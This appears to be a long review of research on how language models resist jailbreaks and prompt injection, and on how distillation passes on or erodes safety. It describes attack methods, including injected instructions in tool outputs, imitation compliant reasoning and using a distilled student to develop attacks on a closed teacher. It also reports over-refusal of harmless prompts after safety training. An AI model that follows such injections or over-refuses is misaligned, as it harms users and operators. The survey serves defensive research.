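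Panfilov and colleagues suggest two reasons for the exceptions. Llama 2 is known to refuse too much, including some harmless requests, so part of its robustness makes it less useful. Llama-3-8B seems to have had adversarial training, which may have covered attacks like those in the study. Later, more capable Llama models follow the same trend as other developers' models, so they lack whatever protected the earlier ones.

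Given these exceptions, the R² of 0.83 shows only that capability predicts resistance among models with a typical amount of safety training. Unusually heavy training can outweigh capability. Even among the other 25 models, the effects of capability and training are hard to separate. Almost all the targets that outscore the strongest attacker are closed models from large developers, and these models probably also had the most safety training. The researchers would have preferred to measure defences by the compute spent on safety training, but developers rarely publish that figure.

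The study also forecasts that human attackers will become less effective as models improve. It gives the human attacker an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8% and uses *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. The predicted ASR against a future model scoring 95% is then about 11%. But the forecast depends heavily on *b*. The paper lists separate fits for 23 targets besides the four exceptions, with median values of about 1.45 for *k* and 1.23 for *b*. With those values, the same attacker's ASR would be about 50%.

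### Separating safety scores from capability

A more general way to check whether a safety test mainly measures capability comes from *Safetywashing*, the 2024 comparison of safety benchmarks mentioned earlier. It has three steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and similar skills.
2. Combine these into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
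3. Calculate the correlation across models between the capability score and the score on the safety test, using the models' ranks.

If the correlation is close to 1, the safety test ranks models in nearly the same order as a capability test would. A developer could then raise its safety score just by releasing a more capable model and present this as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. A correlation close to zero means the test measures something that capability scores miss.

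A high correlation between capability and resistance doesn't prove that capability causes resistance. If developers did more safety training on their more capable models, the two would rise together even if capability contributed nothing. A low correlation doesn't rule out an effect of capability either, since it can result from a noisy test or from models that are too similar in capability.

### Two public competitions

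Gray Swan, the security firm behind the injection benchmark described earlier, has run large competitions in which people attack AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one from spring 2025, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

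The researchers then turned 4,700 of the best attacks into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART) and replayed them on 19 models. Models with higher scores on the science test GPQA tended to resist somewhat better, but the pattern was inconsistent. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini are about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 is roughly ten times as large as GPT-4o and does better on capability benchmarks, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack.

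The later competition, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed, tested only indirect injection. Across about 272,000 attempts, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% per model. These rates had a correlation of −0.31 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. More capable models were therefore slightly more resistant on average, but the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation. With so few models, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 30% of the time (p = 0.3).

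The result is too imprecise to show that capability has no effect. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.7 and +0.3. All 13 models were also fairly capable, so any effect of capability is harder to detect than in a study that includes models with half a billion parameters.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Part of this difference comes from the models taking different tests. Gemini did worst when operating a computer through screenshots, where attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time, and Kimi K2 could not take those tests because it doesn't accept images. Without them, Gemini would still have been the most vulnerable model, but by a smaller margin.

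Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model in the competition, succeeded 1.3% of the time, far below the rate for Gemini. The rate was 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Resistance therefore increased with size among the Claude models, but the largest and smallest differed much less than developers did. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability.

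Training specifically against injection did not guarantee a good result, either. For later tests, the researchers collected up to nine successful attacks per model and scenario from the competition. They found 217 against SecAlign-70B, the larger Meta SecAlign model, about as many as against Kimi K2 (211) and nearly five times as many as against Opus 4.5 (44). Given the limit of nine, those 217 attacks must cover at least 25 scenarios. This fits the earlier finding that adaptive attackers could get past SecAlign's training.

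### Reasoning switched on and off

Dziemian and colleagues also tested Kimi K2 with reasoning on and off, replaying 2,449 attacks that had worked on at least one model. The attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. If anything, this comparison understates the benefit of reasoning, because people had developed some of the attacks against the reasoning version. The measured benefit is modest and comes from a single model.

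Reasoning had mixed effects on other models. Zou and colleagues found that it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. In one of Anthropic's injection tests, without added safeguards, reasoning raised the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5%. For its successor, Opus 5, reasoning lowered the rate slightly, from 4.30% to 3.70%. The difference between the two releases was much larger than the effect of reasoning in Opus 5.

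### Agents at the command line

*INFUSE*, an October 2026 benchmark, also found little connection between capability and resistance. It tested 19 models as agents that type commands into a computer to carry out 40 tasks, such as fixing software or organising files. The researchers planted 56 kinds of attack in the material the agents read, including files and program output. On average, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs, as judged by another language model.

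Across 16 models, the correlation between attack success rate and MMLU-Pro score was −0.28. The comparison left out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the best models at the tasks. GPT-5's attack success rate was above average, while GPT-5.4's was below. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step and carried it out alongside the user's request. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so weak general ability does not explain its high attack success rate.

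Size had no consistent effect within model families. The larger model was more resistant in two families, with the rate falling from 29.9% to 22.0% in Llama and from 18.7% to 13.8% in Gemma. In Qwen2.5, the rate rose from 20.9% at 14 billion parameters to 25.7% at 32 billion, although the two models were about equally good at the tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in the benchmark, 3.2%, but this figure is misleading because many of its runs ended early when they reached a spending limit. A separate check for traces of the attack, such as changed files, gave a rate of 11.4%.

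The software that connects a model to its tools also matters. The researchers took 456 successful attacks and repeated them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model, task and attack the same. Only 22.4% succeeded again. Some decrease was likely anyway, because an attack that works once doesn't always work a second time, but a success rate measured in one tool may be a poor guide to the same model's rate in another.

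### What developers' own reports add

More recent models show even larger differences between developers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results Anthropic published in July 2026 for Gray Swan's injection benchmark. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | ASR within 15 attempts |
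|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Attacks succeeded against Sol ten times as often as against Opus 5. Both are among their developers' most capable models, so a difference in general capability is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The smaller GPT-5.6 models were less robust than Sol, so size or capability may still matter among OpenAI's models.

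Sol improved on GPT-5.5 by less than one point, even though only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against Sol in OpenAI's own test. The two tests cover different kinds of injection, and GPT-5.5 may already have had some of the benefit because OpenAI had trained it with an earlier version of GPT-Red. Still, Sol resisted GPT-Red's direct injections almost perfectly without being comparably resistant to other attackers' injections.

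A company that publishes a comparison with its rivals has an interest in the result. Anthropic used an outside firm's benchmark, which helps, but independent tests of the same models would be stronger evidence.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 11 open models under one fixed attack, a message in a tool's output that is written as if the user had sent it and tells the agent to do something else first. The researchers repeated the test after adding a short policy to the developer's prompt, telling the agent to treat tool outputs as data and ignore instructions in them. The table shows results for eight of the models on Reflection's version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked runs per model in each setting.

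| Model | Tasks completed without attack | ASR without the policy | ASR with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 87.6% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.6% | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Inkling 1T | 83.5% | 43.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.3% | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 60.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

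The models that completed the most tasks were also very resistant, which seems to support the capability hypothesis. But Inkling completed almost as many tasks as Beam and was hijacked 14 times as often. Nemotron's low attack success rate partly reflects its weakness as an agent. DeepSeek V4 Flash and its successor, V4.1 Flash, completed similar shares of tasks, but the attack success rate fell from 17.9% for V4 Flash to zero for V4.1 Flash.

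The policy reduced the attack success rate against Inkling from 43.4% to 1.1% without changing how many ordinary tasks the model completed. Inkling could therefore already tell the attack from the user's request well enough to ignore the attack, but did not do so by default. For this attack, most of the difference between Inkling and the best models is due to disposition.

The attack comes from the public AgentDojo benchmark, so developers may have trained their models on it or something very similar. Reflection notes that the results don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt to the model or the policy. An attack success rate of zero here is therefore much weaker evidence of resistance than the 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark.

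### Why one developer's models cannot isolate size

A developer's small and large models may differ in training recipe as well as size, even when they share a version number. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 over about two months in late 2025. Opus came last, so it could have benefited from newer training.

Test conditions can differ too. In the competition, Haiku 4.5 had reasoning switched on, while Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had it switched off. Differences between their results could therefore come from any combination of size, training and reasoning.

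The effect of size also changes from one test to another. In the table, Haiku is the smallest class of Claude model and Opus the largest. Anthropic ran the browser test on its Chrome extension with safeguards turned off. The attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment, and Anthropic measured the share of attacks that succeeded. Success is counted differently in each test, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

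| Test | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition, version 4.5 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Browser extension, version 4.5 | 12.0% | 13.8% | 8.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark within 15 attempts, version 5 | – | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Anthropic's test without safeguards, version 5, with reasoning | – | 0.93% | 3.70% |

Opus was the most resistant in the first three tests, but Sonnet did better in the last. Mythos 5 was close to Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark but had a success rate of 29.7% in Anthropic's own test. If resistance came mainly from size or general capability, the models would probably rank more consistently. Training that covers some kinds of attack better than others is a more natural explanation, although differences in the scenarios could also contribute.

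OpenAI's models show the same inconsistency. GPT-5 was more vulnerable than the smaller GPT-5-Nano in *INFUSE*, while Sol was more resistant than the smaller GPT-5.6 models on Gray Swan's benchmark.

Comparing successive releases doesn't separate the effects of capability and training either, because the two usually change together. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that improvement may come from the collection, which included 344 attacks that had worked on the older model and none developed against the newer one.

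Safeguards outside the model also affect these comparisons. With Anthropic's improved safeguards, the rates in the browser test fell to 2.4% for Haiku 4.5, 1.9% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.4% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, but the differences had nearly disappeared. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. These results describe a whole product, so a developer could improve them without making the model itself more resistant.

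### How the attacker changes the result

The findings on capability may conflict partly because the attackers differed. For example, The Decoder describes a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks on which a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 was about nine times as likely to succeed as in the public competition.

In the jailbreak study, every attacker was an open model, and the most capable targets outscored all of them. This matters because, in the fitted lines for Qwen2.5, a weak attacker makes the larger model look much safer than the smaller one, while a strong attacker defeats both. The competitions attracted skilled people who could revise their attacks and reuse a trick that had worked on another model. In the injection competition, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Against attackers like these, a target's capability may provide little protection,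 so differences in training may explain more of the results.

A weakness of this explanation is that most attempts in the injection competition failed, so the participants did not overwhelm the models as the strong attacker does in the Qwen2.5 example. Their success rate was much higher, though, when measured by scenario instead of by attempt.

An attacker's general capability also doesn't perfectly predict its skill at attacking. The jailbreak study assumes that MMLU-Pro scores reflect both, but acknowledges that a weaker model trained specifically to attack could break this assumption. GPT-Red, which learned from repeated attacks on other models, shows how effective such training can be.

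The type of attack probably matters too. Panfilov and colleagues tested jailbreaks, where a more capable model may recognise that the answer to a disguised request would be harmful. An indirect injection may ask for something that looks ordinary, such as marking an email as read, so general knowledge is less useful for detecting it.

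## What small distilled models inherit from their teachers

Small models are not always easy to manipulate. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in Gray Swan's competition, was much harder to hijack than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But many small models learn much of their skill by distillation, from a teacher model's examples, which may include nothing about resisting attacks. A student trained on such examples may not learn its teacher's resistance, and may even lose some of its own.

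### Two forms of distillation

Response-based distillation trains the student on the teacher's text, and probability-based distillation trains it on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.

Suppose the teacher has written a response whose token at position *t* is *y*ₜ. At that position, the teacher gives each possible token *v* a probability *p*ₜ(*v*), and the student gives it *q*ₜ(*v*). The losses for this response are

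response-based loss = −Σₜ log *q*ₜ(*y*ₜ)

probability-based loss = Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) log[*p*ₜ(*v*) / *q*ₜ(*v*)].

The first is small when the student gives the teacher's text a high probability. The second is zero when the two models give identical probabilities at every position.

For example, suppose the first word of the teacher's reply to a borderline request starts a refusal 80% of the time and an answer 20% of the time, while the student is evenly split. If the teacher refused, the response-based loss for this word is −log 0.5 = 0.69, and training on this response alone would push the student towards always refusing. The probability-based loss is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19, and it pushes the student towards refusing 80% of the time. With many responses to the same request, the response-based loss also pushes the student towards 80%, because about one response in five will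 be an answer.

Each example carries more information when it includes the teacher's token probabilities, but the developer needs access to them. Response-based distillation works with any teacher whose text the developer can collect.

### Behaviour outside the training data

The total loss is a sum over the training prompts, so if every prompt is a mathematics problem, no part of the loss depends on how the student answers a harmful request or treats a planted instruction. Suppose two teachers write identical solutions to every problem, but only one of them refuses harmful requests. Response-based distillation produces the same student from both, so the student can't have learned to refuse from the one that refuses.

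The student's behaviour on other prompts can still change, because the same parameters process every prompt. It might detect attacks better after learning to check each step in a proof, but learning to start at once on any request might stop it from refusing.

Even harmless training data can weaken refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested three student models before and after distillation on harmless instructions. In all three, the attack success rate rose on most safety benchmarks. On one benchmark, a Gemma student's rate almost tripled, rising by 35 percentage points. Refusals weakened less when the training examples did not use the students' chat format. This may be because the students learned to associate the new behavior partly with a format that users' requests don't have.

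Students can also pick up traits from a teacher's text that its content does not reveal, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher prompted to be obsessed with cats wrote continuations of number sequences, and students trained on the numbers sometimes became fond of cats too. The paper links this to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices, so the effect may not occur in all distillation.

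Students also inherit hidden traits unevenly. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), one teacher had trained on the questions of a science benchmark, and its students improved on that benchmark even when they saw only number sequences. Another teacher had a hidden tendency to refuse prompts containing a certain trigger, which passed weakly through text and much more strongly through probabilities. Text alone therefore transferred benchmark knowledge better than this disposition, although deliberately planted refusals may not behave like ordinary ones.

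### Three causes of weakness

A distilled model may be easy to manipulate because it is too small to learn resistance, because it started from a model with little safety training, or because of its distillation data. The data may contain no examples of attacks, or training on it may weaken refusals that the starting model already had.

Comparing a student with its teacher mixes the effects of size, starting model and training data. Comparing a student with its own starting model holds size fixed, and comparing students that differ only in their training data holds both size and starting model fixed.

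### Fifty-nine small models

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 instruction-tuned models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They gave each model 70 harmful questions under 12 kinds of attack, including asking directly. A classifier judged whether each response was harmful. The models had no tools, so the results don't cover indirect injection.

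Overall, 61.0% of the models had an average ASR above 40%, and 37.3% gave harmful responses to more than half of the plain questions. But models of similar size differed greatly:

| Model | Parameters | ASR, plain questions | Average ASR, all 12 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 Instruct | 1.5 billion | 10.0% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Instruct | 1 billion | 21.4% | 29.1% |
| SmolLM2 Instruct | 1.7 billion | 44.3% | 52.8% |
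| StableLM 2 Chat | 1.6 billion | 75.7% | 68.0% |

Across all 59 models, the rank correlation between size and average ASR was 0.11, indistinguishable from zero. For comparison, the researchers tested two larger models. Qwen3 had almost the same average ASR at 14 billion parameters (40.6%) as at 4 billion (40.5%). The 12-billion-parameter StableLM 2 did much better than its small counterpart on plain questions, at 18.6%, but still had an average ASR of 51.4%.

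Models with greater general ability resisted some attacks better and others worse. Those that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were better at resisting harmful questions asked plainly, with a correlation of −0.71 between MMLU score and attack success rate (ASR). They were worse at resisting a conversation that starts harmlessly and gradually becomes harmful (0.54) and an elaborate prompt refined by automated search (0.55).

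Much of this reversal probably comes from weak models failing to follow the attack. The elaborate prompt never succeeded against the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma-3 but succeeded 92.9% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues found that models that seemed to resist complex attacks often gave irrelevant replies. The trend may reverse again in more capable models. Panfilov and colleagues tested targets that included leading commercial models and found that the more capable ones were harder to jailbreak.

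Training made a large difference between models of the same size. On plain questions, the attack success rate was 18.6% for a version of MiniCPM-2B trained only on example responses and 45.7% for a version with an extra stage of preference training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the preference data rewarded helpfulness without covering enough harmful requests.

They also gave adversarial training to three of the more vulnerable models, the smallest of which had 500 million parameters. The average attack success rate fell from 58% to 10%, although the gradual conversation attack worked about as well as before. These models therefore learned to resist many attacks despite their small size, even if what they learned was narrow.

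### Students of DeepSeek-R1

The best-studied distilled models are the students of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which the Chinese developer released in early 2025. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek trained these students from existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples of R1's output. R1, which has 671 billion parameters, had gone through reinforcement learning with a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts. The students had no reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek documents no separate safety training for them. They could therefore inherit the effects of R1's safety training only through the samples.

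Wang and colleagues report that the Qwen students were more vulnerable than the Qwen2.5-Math models they started from, especially to plain questions. The attack success rate on these was 27.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter student and 51.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one, so the larger student did worse. When given a harmful question, the students nearly always began their reasoning by working out how to answer it, as they would for a mathematics problem.

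The results are better for other attacks. Across all 12, the average attack success rate was 28.9% against the smaller student and 40.3% against the ordinary Qwen2.5 Instruct model of the same size. This doesn't contradict the finding, because the student didn't start from the Instruct model, but it shows that the student was not unusually weak for its size.

To test whether the training data was responsible, Wang and colleagues added two other student models of the same size and from the same teacher family, both trained on examples of reasoning about safety.

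| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | Average ASR, all 12 attacks |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 28.9% |
| STAR1-R1-Distill | 6.7% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 1.6% |

Size can't explain these differences. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can learn to refuse nearly all of these attacks if its training data covers safety. But the evaluation didn't measure how often the models refused harmless requests, so some of the improvement may come from excessive caution. The three students also come from different developers and may differ in other ways.

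Two studies from 2025 found similar effects. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* reports that a distilled R1 model lost safety performance in every test. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, six R1 students were 2.17% less accurate than their starting models at identifying risky content in Chinese. After further safety training, students of this kind did better than the starting models, so they could still learn safety after distillation.

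Qwen3-8B may be a similar case for indirect injection. It was the most vulnerable of the eight models that Dong and colleagues tested, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* notes that it too was trained by distillation, without the reinforcement learning that its teacher received. One model isn't enough to show that this training caused its vulnerability.

### A large student that lost its refusals

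In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to much larger models. They tested 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters on five sets of harmful requests, which included 56 jailbreak techniques. Size had no consistent effect. Larger models were safer in the Gemma family but less safe in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and R1-distilled families.

The researchers also tried steering a model with text that imitates compliant reasoning, which they put either in the user's message or at the start of the model's response. They counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful.

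Some developers train an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model from the same base, which allows a comparison at the same size. The reasoning versions were generally more vulnerable to jailbreaks and to imitation reasoning in the user's message. They usually held up better when the text was placed at the start of their own response, perhaps because they had room to reconsider. Ministral-3 was an exception, since its instruction-tuned version was consistently safer.

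The scoring rule counts harmful text in the reasoning as well as in the answer, so it probably makes reasoning look worse than it is for users who see only the answer. Li and colleagues tested four models whose reasoning can be turned on and off, without adding imitation reasoning. On one benchmark, unsafe responses averaged 9.3% with reasoning off and 16.3% with it on. The rate with reasoning on was 10.8% when only the final answers were counted, so most of the difference came from harmful text in the reasoning.

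The models distilled from R1 had mixed results. Those built on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B resisted imitation reasoning in the user's message better than their starting models did. For Qwen3-8B, distillation lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on one benchmark from 16.1% to 9.0%. When the imitation reasoning was placed at the start of the model's own response, the ASR hardly changed, going from 36.5% to 37.3%. The models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-14B showed little improvement.

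The largest student did far worse than its starting model. On one benchmark, AdvBench, with imitation reasoning in the user's message, the attack success rate rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after distillation. Li and colleagues give the starting model as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but DeepSeek lists the newer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so the baseline may be slightly off, though both have 70 billion parameters.

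Size did not protect this student, which had ten times as many parameters as the one built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A model that large can clearly refuse these requests, because the Llama model nearly always did so before distillation, with the same number of parameters.

The starting model may help explain the size of the loss. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct already had safety training, which distillation could undo. Qwen2.5-32B was a base model with few trained refusals to lose, and it may have gained something useful from R1's reasoning. Li and colleagues attribute the outcome to the share of training data given to each goal, such as reasoning or safety, but they did not test this by varying the share.

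### Mixed effects on other behaviour

Distillation does not make every safety-related behaviour worse. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared four R1 students (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) with instruction-tuned models of the same size and family. The table shows averages, and lower is better in every row.

| Measure | Instruction-tuned models | R1 students |
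|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score when continuing toxic text | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped responses | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Refusals to judge harmless moral questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Private details leaked after examples of leaking | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Private details leaked after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |

The students protected private details much better, partly by refusing more often. But they also refused almost a third of harmless moral questions, and on a separate set of harmful requests, distilled models scored 20% for safety, compared with 80% for instruction-tuned models. The students therefore refused different requests, often the wrong ones, rather than simply becoming more or less cautious.

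The toxicity average also hides opposite changes:

| Student | Toxicity of the instruction-tuned model | Toxicity of the student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 11.9% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 32.6% | 15.7% |
| Llama 8B | 8.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 27.4% | 22.4% |

The instruction-tuned models range from 8.1% to 32.6%, but the students only from 15.7% to 23.3%. This narrower range is consistent with training on the same teacher's output having pulled different models towards similar behaviour. Whether a student counts as an improvement therefore depends on which instruction-tuned model it is compared with. The students also did not always start from those models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, for example, began as a mathematics model.

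Kini and colleagues also measured how far a student's responses had drifted from those of the instruction-tuned model:

drift = average of log[*P*(*y*|*x*) / *Q*(*y*|*x*)],

where *P* is the probability under the student, *Q* is the probability under the instruction-tuned model, and the average covers responses *y* that the student writes to prompts *x*. This is the same kind of quantity as the probability-based loss, but here it measures distance from an earlier model instead of from a teacher.

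For the smallest student, drift was 12.3 on questions about the news and 357 on neutral toxicity prompts. Long responses increase drift because small differences add up over many tokens. Drift also doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad. Ordinary instruction tuning, which is meant to improve a model, produced a drift of 13.4 on the same news questions.

### Weaknesses shared by teacher and student

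A student model can share its teacher's weaknesses without being trained on the teacher's answers to harmful requests. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied why a jailbreak found on one model sometimes works on another. They tested 10,329 attack prompts on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and measured how similarly each pair of models represents harmless text.

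For this measure, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's hidden state at the end of each one. They then listed the 100 prompts with the closest hidden states to each prompt. The similarity of two models is

similarity = (neighbours on both models' lists) / (neighbours on either list).

If two models share 44 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, their similarity is 44/156, or 0.28, and if they share 59, it rises to 59/141, or 0.42. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other.

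The researchers next used distillation to make models more similar. They trained three students on other model families' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included 5,120 refusals that the student had generated before training, to preserve its ability to refuse. With Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42.

In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, both for a fixed set of attacks and for attacks developed against the student. The teacher had not changed, so the student must have become a better predictor of the teacher's existing weaknesses.

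Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit how models represent text, and that gaps in safety training don't fully explain them. If two models represent ordinary prompts similarly, a prompt that misleads one is more likely to mislead the other. A student that learns its teacher's representations from harmless answers could acquire the same weaknesses, even though nothing in its training data looks like an attack.

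The evidence for this is indirect. The experiment measured whether attacks found on students worked on teachers, not whether students became more vulnerable to attacks that already worked on their teachers. It also counted only attacks that were strong against the current student. If distillation had made a student harder to attack, the attacks that counted would have been stronger, and might have worked on the teacher more often for that reason alone. The researchers tested only three student-teacher pairs, with one training setup and one method of developing new attacks.

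The student's training data also had to include refusals, although harmless answers were enough to bring its representations closer to the teacher's. A student may therefore inherit its teacher's weaknesses along with its skill, but it needs separate examples to learn resistance. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), in which an attempt to distil safety made the student less safe, suggests that a student might even magnify a teacher's small flaws.

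Shared weaknesses also put the teacher at risk. An attacker who can't inspect a closed model could train a student on its harmless answers and look for attacks on the student, without sending the teacher a suspicious request until an attack was ready. For this reason, Angell and colleagues recommend safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers, which a developer can test and upgrade without retraining the model.

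## Distillation as a way to pass on safety

If a student doesn't learn its teacher's resistance to manipulation because the training data included no attacks to resist, a developer can add the missing examples. Under this proposal, the developer makes a large teacher resistant, then trains cheaper students on the teacher's responses to harmful requests and other attacks. The developer does the expensive safety work once, and every student benefits.

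In the simplest version, the student copies the teacher's refusals. In others, it also copies the reasoning that led to them, often from a teacher whose prompt included safety rules.

### Learning rules that are no longer in the prompt

Written rules can make a model much more resistant to manipulation, but they lengthen every prompt, and the developer has to choose which rules to include. Context distillation trains a model to act as if the rules were in its prompt. A teacher model responds to requests with the rules in its prompt, and a student model learns to give the same responses without them. For example, a rule might forbid a library's assistant from revealing what other members have borrowed. When a user asks about another member's loans, the teacher has the rule in its prompt and politely declines. The student then trains on the question and the reply, without the rule.

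The best-known example is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes as the company's method for its o-series reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Put the relevant part of the safety policy in the prompt, and have the model reason about the policy before it responds.
3. Keep the responses that score well with a reward model that can also see the policy.
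4. Remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the reasoning and responses.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, while refusing fewer harmless requests. The announcement doesn't include the dataset size or any measure of lost ability. The models also differ in many ways besides this training, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

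OpenAI's teacher and student are the same model, so the student can certainly do what the teacher did. This is less certain when the student is much smaller.

### Safety reasoning for smaller students

Two teams tried this on the five R1-distilled models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) started with about 530,000 harmful instructions and removed near-duplicates, leaving 40,961. They prompted R1 with each instruction and a relevant safety policy, then had GPT-4o score the responses for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. From the 2,368 that got full marks on all three, they chose a varied set of 1,000.

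Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, used 15,000 examples, 10,000 of them plain harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreaks. They had found that R1 often identified a risk in its reasoning but complied anyway. Giving it detailed policies didn't always help, because its reasoning sometimes put a request in a less restricted category. So they instructed R1 to refuse if it found a clear risk, and discarded any response in which it didn't refuse.

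The table shows each student before and after the extra training. The STAR-1 column gives the average share of safe responses on four sets of harmful requests. The other two columns show how often the RealSafe-R1 students fully refused prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound similar.

| Student | Safe responses, STAR-1 | Unsafe prompts refused, RealSafe-R1 | Harmless prompts refused, RealSafe-R1 |
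|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% → 90.3% | 35.5% → 85.5% | 18.0% → 72.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% → 93.3% | 35.5% → 98.0% | 8.4% → 88.8% |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% → 94.6% | 24.5% → 87.0% | 6.8% → 35.6% |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% → 95.6% | 24.5% → 87.0% | 4.8% → 23.6% |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% → 96.1% | 26.5% → 81.0% | 4.8% → 18.8% |

Both methods greatly increased refusals of harmful requests with little effect on reasoning scores. STAR-1 lowered average reasoning scores by 1.1 points, with changes ranging from a loss of 3.0 to a gain of 1.3. For RealSafe-R1, the average score on mathematics, science and programming tests changed by less than two points in either direction.

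The RealSafe-R1 paper's results show a large increase in refusals of harmless prompts, although the paper calls it slight. After training, the 7-billion-parameter student refused 98.0% of unsafe prompts and 88.8% of harmless ones. The difference between the two rates fell from 27 points before training to 9 after it, so the student became worse at telling unsafe prompts from harmless ones. In the 32-billion-parameter student, the difference grew from 22 points to 62. The small students seem to have learned to refuse without learning as much as the larger ones about when to refuse. Size may not be the only reason, since the two smallest students began as mathematics models.

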